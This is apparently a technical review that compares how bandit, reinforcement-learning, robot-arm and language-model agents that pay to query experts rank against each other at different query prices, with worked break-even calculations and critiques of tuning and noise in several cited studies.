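| NeuralUCB | 4.185 (18) | 4.223 (7.4) | 4.190 (5.8) | 4.169 (1.9) | 4.189 (0.8) | 4.182 (0) |
| CUSUM-LinUCB | 4.333 (39) | 4.331 (25) | 4.328 (16) | 4.362 (10) | 4.415 (6.5) | 4.666 (4.8) |
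| GLR-LinUCB | 4.349 (55) | 4.489 (48) | 4.557 (39) | 4.574 (31) | 4.641 (19) | 5.113 (10) |
| Never asks | 4.182 | 4.182 | 4.182 | 4.182 | 4.182 | 4.182 |

Response-Aware UCB has the lowest cost at every fee. As the fee rises, its query rate falls from 96% to 0.1%, and its lead over the best rival shrinks from 0.311 to 0.008. The published query rates are consistent with a test of 2,000 rounds. If the test was that long, the method made only two queries at the highest fee, and its lead there depends on them.

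The order of the rivals changes with the fee. SharedLinUCB is the best of them at the lowest fee, LinTS at 0.51 and 0.85, and NeuralUCB at 1.28 and 2.13. At the highest fee those three tie because none of them makes any queries. Some of these changes could easily be noise. LinTS leads SharedLinUCB by 0.034 at a fee of 0.51 and by 0.003 at 0.85, and its standard deviation over five seeds is about 0.04 at both.

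The clearest reversal is between SharedLinUCB and NeuralUCB. SharedLinUCB is ahead by 0.163 at the lowest fee and behind by 0.073 at a fee of 1.28, and both gaps are more than 2.5 times the standard error from NeuralUCB's seeds. But at 1.28 NeuralUCB beats never asking by only 0.013, and it does well there mainly because it rarely asks.

The seeds vary only the methods' random choices. Four of the eight methods make none, so their results have no measure of uncertainty. Every run also uses the same stretch of weather, so the ranking might be different in another winter.

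Correcting the answers probably explains most of Response-Aware UCB's lead. In a separate comparison at the lowest fee, Montreuil and colleagues gave the same correction to simpler query rules. An agent that asked in every round and took the experts in a fixed rotation had a cost of 3.974, below the best rival's 4.022. A more ordinary optimistic rule with the correction matched Response-Aware UCB exactly, at 3.728. These results are good evidence for correcting experts' answers, but because Response-Aware UCB asked in every round, they provide little evidence about whether it picks the right moments to ask. Timing would matter more at higher fees, where the researchers didn't repeat the comparison.

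The steep drop in the query rate between fees of 0.51 and 0.85 is also less important than it looks. Without fees, the method's average error is 3.58 when it asks in 79% of rounds and 3.94 when it asks in 9.7%. By the usual break-even formula, the two versions have the same error plus fees at a fee of 0.52, which is almost exactly the second fee in the table, 0.51. At that fee, asking in 9.7% of rounds would have given a total of 3.991 instead of 3.984, so slightly different data could have produced a reported query rate of 10% instead of 79%.

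### Cost should never fall as the price rises

SleepingLinUCB's cost falls from 4.444 at a fee of 1.28 to 4.190 at a fee of 8.52. An agent that made the best use of its options couldn't do better at a higher fee, because it could act the same way at the lower fee and pay no more. If SleepingLinUCB had queried as rarely at 1.28 as it did at 8.52, and on the same rounds, its cost would have been 4.183 instead of 4.444.

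For five of the seven rivals, cost drops at least once as the fee rises. CUSUM-LinUCB's drops are tiny and well within the noise. SleepingLinUCB and SharedLinUCB make no random choices, so differences between random seeds can't explain their drops.

The agent that never asks provides another check. It costs 4.182 at every fee, so a well-tuned method should never cost more than that. At a fee of 2.13, all seven rivals do. D-LinUCB and GLR-LinUCB pass the first check because their costs rise steadily, but D-LinUCB costs more than never asking at five of the six fees, and GLR-LinUCB and CUSUM-LinUCB do at all six. Even with every fee refunded, neither GLR-LinUCB nor CUSUM-LinUCB would do better than an agent that never asked.

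Giving each method an equal search over settings evidently didn't leave them all equally well tuned. The best settings on the tuning data may not have suited the weather in the test, or no setting in the search may have kept some methods from querying at a middling fee. These methods take the fee into account when choosing whether to query, so settings that lead to no queries at 8.52 can still lead to many at 1.28. A learning agent also has to pay for some answers before it can learn that they aren't worth the fee.

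A simple remedy is to let the tuning procedure choose "never ask" for any method, or give a method an inflated fee when that lowers its real cost. If it had always chosen correctly, no rival would have cost more than 4.182. Response-Aware UCB would still have come first at every fee, but most of the differences among the rivals at 1.28 and 2.13 would have disappeared. The order of the methods at those fees therefore partly reflects which ones happened to stop asking.

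The winner's tuning wasn't perfect either. At a fee of 1.28, the behaviour it learned for a fee of 0.85 would have cost 4.065 instead of 4.079. Montreuil and colleagues also tuned it twice at the lowest fee, for two experiments on the same data, and got costs of 3.711 and 3.728. That difference of 0.017 is twice its lead at the highest fee.

An ideal agent's query rate should never rise with the price, but SleepingLinUCB's rises from 18% to 24% when the fee goes from 0.85 to 1.28. Language models can break this rule much more consistently. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) tested seven models that could consult an expert for a fixed fee plus a charge for waiting. Six of the seven asked more often at the highest waiting charge than with no waiting charge, by 3.7 to 15.1 percentage points. Even when asking was certain to lower their score,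 the models asked in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases. Estimating such a model's total query charges at a high price from its query rate at a low price would therefore give too low a figure.

### Paying for a third score

*Controlled Acquisition and Abstention in Three-Channel Score Conflicts* (Geng, 2026) found a reversal in ranking between an agent that acquires information at a price and a simple majority vote. The data are artificial. Each case has a hidden yes-or-no answer and three scores that stand for evidence from audio, video and text. A normal score is close to +1 for yes and −1 for no, but the program that generates the data corrupts the scores in three quarters of the test cases.

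The agent starts with the audio and video scores. It requests the text score if the first two disagree or if either is weaker than 0.35. It answers only when two scores of at least that strength agree, and otherwise abstains. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Each request costs 0.10, and abstaining in a case that calls for an answer loses an extra 0.20. Abstaining counts as the correct decision for one kind of corruption, which Geng calls ambiguity.

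The majority vote uses all three scores from the start at no cost and always gives an answer. Geng kept both sets of decisions fixed and rescored them at other costs, using averages over 83 seeds. The last column below shows a further calculation, in which the majority vote is charged for the text score in every case.

| Cost of a request | Extra cost of abstaining | Agent that can ask | Majority vote | Majority vote that pays |
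|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.578 | 0.252 | 0.252 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.481 | 0.252 | 0.152 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.385 | 0.252 | 0.052 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.192 | 0.252 | −0.148 |

The agent beats the majority vote at the first three pairs of costs and loses at the last. The standard deviation between seeds is below 0.02 across 83 seeds, so the reversal isn't noise. But the request price and the extra cost of abstaining rise together, and the request price alone isn't enough to cause the reversal. The agent asks in 63.7% of cases and abstains in about 16% of cases when it should have answered. With the extra cost of abstaining held at 0.20, the break-even request price is about 0.46. At 0.40, the agent would still lead, 0.29 to 0.25.

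The comparison also charges the asking agent for the text score but gives it to the majority vote for free. If both were charged, the majority vote would lose at all four pairs of costs. A fairer comparison is with an agent that starts with the same two scores as the asking agent, never buys the third, and abstains whenever the asking agent would have asked. In a smaller test with five seeds at the usual costs, the abstaining agent scored 0.110 and the asking agent scored 0.484. Against the abstaining agent, asking is worthwhile up to a price of about 0.69 per request, well above any price in the table.

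The reward scheme has a larger effect than the costs. The test includes both ambiguity and a "mixed" corruption, and each produces one positive score, one negative score and one near zero, in random positions. No rule can guess the answer better than a coin toss in either case, but abstaining earns a point for ambiguity and loses one for mixed corruption, plus the extra charge.

The only clue that separates ambiguity from mixed corruption is the score near zero, which has a standard deviation of 0.13 under ambiguity and 0.40 under mixed corruption. A normal distribution centered on zero stays within 0.35 of zero about 99% of the time with the smaller spread and 62% with the larger. The agent abstained at nearly the same rates, 99.2% and 62.7%. The 0.35 threshold, which Geng fixed before the test, therefore happens to suit this reward scheme well. When Geng scored every abstention as an error,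 the agent fell to −0.064 at the usual costs, far below the majority vote. Quadrupling both costs hurt the agent only about half as much.

In another of Geng's tests, the ranking changes with the budget but not with the price. The agent must buy the third score in an exact share of cases, at 0.10 each, and the methods differ in how they choose the cases. A trained selector did better than random choice when the budget covered 10% or 25% of cases, and worse at 50% and 63.7%. Random requests gained nothing even before the charge, so a user who can set the budget has no reason to prefer them at any price. The trained selector with a 10% budget beats making no requests at any price below about 0.24. But a user who had to buy the score in half of all cases would prefer random choice.

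### Why a longer run acts like a lower price

Experiments with more than one price go back to a 2016 workshop paper by Krueger and colleagues. In bandits that lasted 10,000 rounds, they charged either 2 or 50 per query. Two of the four rules they compared ignored the price and sometimes did badly as a result. Their own rule never quite came first, but it was more reliable across the two prices.

Tests on larger tasks also ran for 4,096 episodes, at query prices of 1 and 10. One task was a chain of ten states with a reward only at the far end. At the higher price, never querying did remarkably well on the chain, probably because the task was hard and the agent began with optimistic beliefs about the rewards. One of the simple querying rules asked up to 25 times about each action in each state. With two actions per state, that allows 500 queries, which would cost 5,000 at the higher price,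 or more than 1 per episode.

Rules that estimated the value of each reward before asking had higher returns in the chain than their rivals, but they asked so often that they ranked lower once query costs were subtracted. They would have ranked higher if the price per query had been low enough. Krueger and colleagues warned that these experiments were too limited to be a rigorous evaluation.

Relative to the length of the run, Krueger and colleagues' price of 50 per query was lower than the 0.5 that Schulze and Evans charged in 2018. Rewards were 0 or 1 in both studies, but Krueger and colleagues' bandit lasted 10,000 rounds and Schulze and Evans's lasted at most 50. One query therefore cost 0.005 per round in the first study and at least 0.01 in the second.

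The length of the run matters because an agent pays for a piece of information once and can use it in every later round. In Schulze and Evans's bandit, the agent chooses between two options and starts out expecting each to succeed half the time. Under its starting beliefs, one observed success raises its estimate for that option to 75%, and one failure lowers it to 25%. After a success it should stay with the option, and after a failure it should switch to the other one, which it still expects to succeed half the time. On average it then expects a success rate of 62.5% instead of 50%. Over a run of $T$ rounds, the first query is therefore worth

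$$0.125\,(T-1),$$

even if the agent never asks again. At a price of 0.5, that query breaks even in a run of 5 rounds. With 30 rounds it would be worth buying at any price up to 3.6, and with 50 rounds at any price up to 6.1.

The same relation holds more generally. Suppose $n$ queries near the start of a run raise the return per episode to $g(n)$ for the rest of it. Over $E$ episodes, the net return is approximately

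$$E\,g(n)-c\,n=E\left[g(n)-\frac{c}{E}\,n\right].$$

Doubling the number of episodes has roughly the same effect on the best number of queries as halving the price of a query. One of Krueger and colleagues' rules reflects this by setting the number of queries in proportion to the remaining episodes divided by the price. The approximation gets worse if the agent spends much of the run gathering information, since it can't use an answer in episodes that have already passed.

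Schulze and Evans kept the price at 0.5 and ran their agents for 30 or 50 episodes. By this argument, going from 30 to 50 is like cutting the price to 0.3. Their agent BAMCP++ plans by simulating many possible futures, including what it might learn from a query. The main comparison is First-N, which queries the first N times. In the Late Fork tasks, the only real choice comes at the last step, so the earlier rewards aren't worth a query. In the Early Fork tasks, that choice comes at the first step, and all the later rewards matter. The number in each task's name is its length. The returns below are net of query costs, and the best possible totals are 30 and 50.

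| Task | BAMCP++, 30 episodes | First-N, 30 episodes | BAMCP++, 50 episodes | First-N, 50 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fork 4 | 28.2 | 26.1 | 45.2 | 46.3 |
| Late Fork 5 | 27.4 | 25.6 | 43.5 | 45.2 |
| Early Fork 4 | 25.9 | 24.5 | 41.2 | 43.2 |
| Early Fork 5 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 32.9 | 42.9 |

BAMCP++ leads on all four tasks with 30 episodes, but First-N leads on all four with 50. Schulze and Evans attribute this partly to First-N asking indiscriminately, since a longer run gives it more time to use what it learns, much as a lower price would make its queries more worthwhile. They also point out that BAMCP++ has far more possible futures to consider in a longer run, while the number of simulations stayed at 200,000 per step, so the change in ranking may not be due to price alone.

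The second reason seems to matter more. First-N falls short of the best possible total by about the same amount at both lengths (3.9 and 3.7 on Late Fork 4), as one would expect if it makes its queries early and then acts well. BAMCP++'s shortfall on that task grows from 1.8 to 4.8. If it had grown only in proportion to the number of episodes, BAMCP++ would have scored 47.0 and kept its lead. It would also have kept its lead on Late Fork 5 and tied with First-N on Early Fork 4. The planner must therefore have made worse decisions in the longer runs, at least on the Late Fork tasks. With more simulations, it might have stayed ahead.

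Some of the gaps are also uncertain. First-N has a standard deviation between runs of 5.3 to 8.8 with 50 episodes, and it leads by only 1 to 2 points on three of the tasks. On Early Fork 5, BAMCP++ leads by only 0.1 with 30 episodes.

### Recovering a break-even price from a single one

Muraleedharan and Anamika report results for their robot arm at only one price, 0.05 per query. At that price, the published net returns are practically the same as the returns without any charge. The agent that always asks makes 1.33 queries per successful grasp, which reduces its return of about 198 by less than 0.07.

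We can still work out the ranking at other prices from the table, if the returns and query counts are both averages per episode. Adding the query charges back gives returns of 198.47 for always asking and 196.63 for random asking, which uses 0.63 queries. Always asking returns 1.84 more for 0.70 more queries, so the two break even at a price of about 2.6. Always asking has the highest net return below that price, random asking has the highest from there to about 168, and never asking has the highest above that. SPARQ doesn't lead at any price, because random asking has a higher return and uses slightly fewer queries.

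These prices are rough because they come from an experiment without repeated seeds. An error of 1 point in the gap between always asking and asking at random would move the break-even price between them by 1.4. The unit of return is also unclear. A successful grasp earns 1 point, plus a bonus for moving towards the cube, yet the returns are close to 200. During training, the agent's reward also includes a term for the oracle's feedback. If the published returns include that term, asking raises the score directly, whether or not it helps the robot, and the true break-even prices would be lower.

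### Putting the prices on one scale

A fee of 0.17 squared degrees can't be compared directly with a charge of 0.05 points for a robot arm because the units differ. Dividing each price by the average gain from a query helps. That gain is the break-even price, at which an agent that asks does as well as a similar one that never asks. YRC-Bench's prices are already relative, but to the expert's mean reward. In the table, the asking agents are Response-Aware UCB at the lowest fee, Geng's threshold agent and the robot that asks at random.

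| Task | Prices tested | Average gain per query | Price as a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jena temperatures | 0.17 to 8.52 | 0.66 | 26% to 1,290% |
| Three-score conflicts | 0 to 0.40 | 0.69 | 0% to 58% |
| Robot arm | 0.05 | 168 | 0.03% |

Only the Jena experiment includes prices above the average gain from a query, and at those prices most of its methods did worse than an agent that never asks. Testing only the lowest price would have missed this problem. Geng's highest price is still well below the average gain, so the agent's loss to the majority vote doesn't show that its queries had stopped being worthwhile. Queries were almost free in the robot arm experiment, so it provides very little evidence of how well any of the agents economises on them.

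The studies also differ in what they hold fixed. Montreuil and colleagues let each method respond to the new price, so their results reflect both the quality of the method and how well it was tuned. Geng kept decisions fixed, which avoids the tuning problem, but an agent might sensibly ask less often at a price of 0.40 than at 0.10. Reporting both kinds of result for the same agents would separate the two effects.

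Readers could do more of this themselves if studies reported break-even prices. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) does so for four language-model agents, though it penalizes running cost in dollars instead of queries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the highest net score until the penalty reaches 5.14 percentage points of success per dollar, above which o4-mini ranks first. So of these two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the better choice if a completed task is worth more than about $19 to the user.
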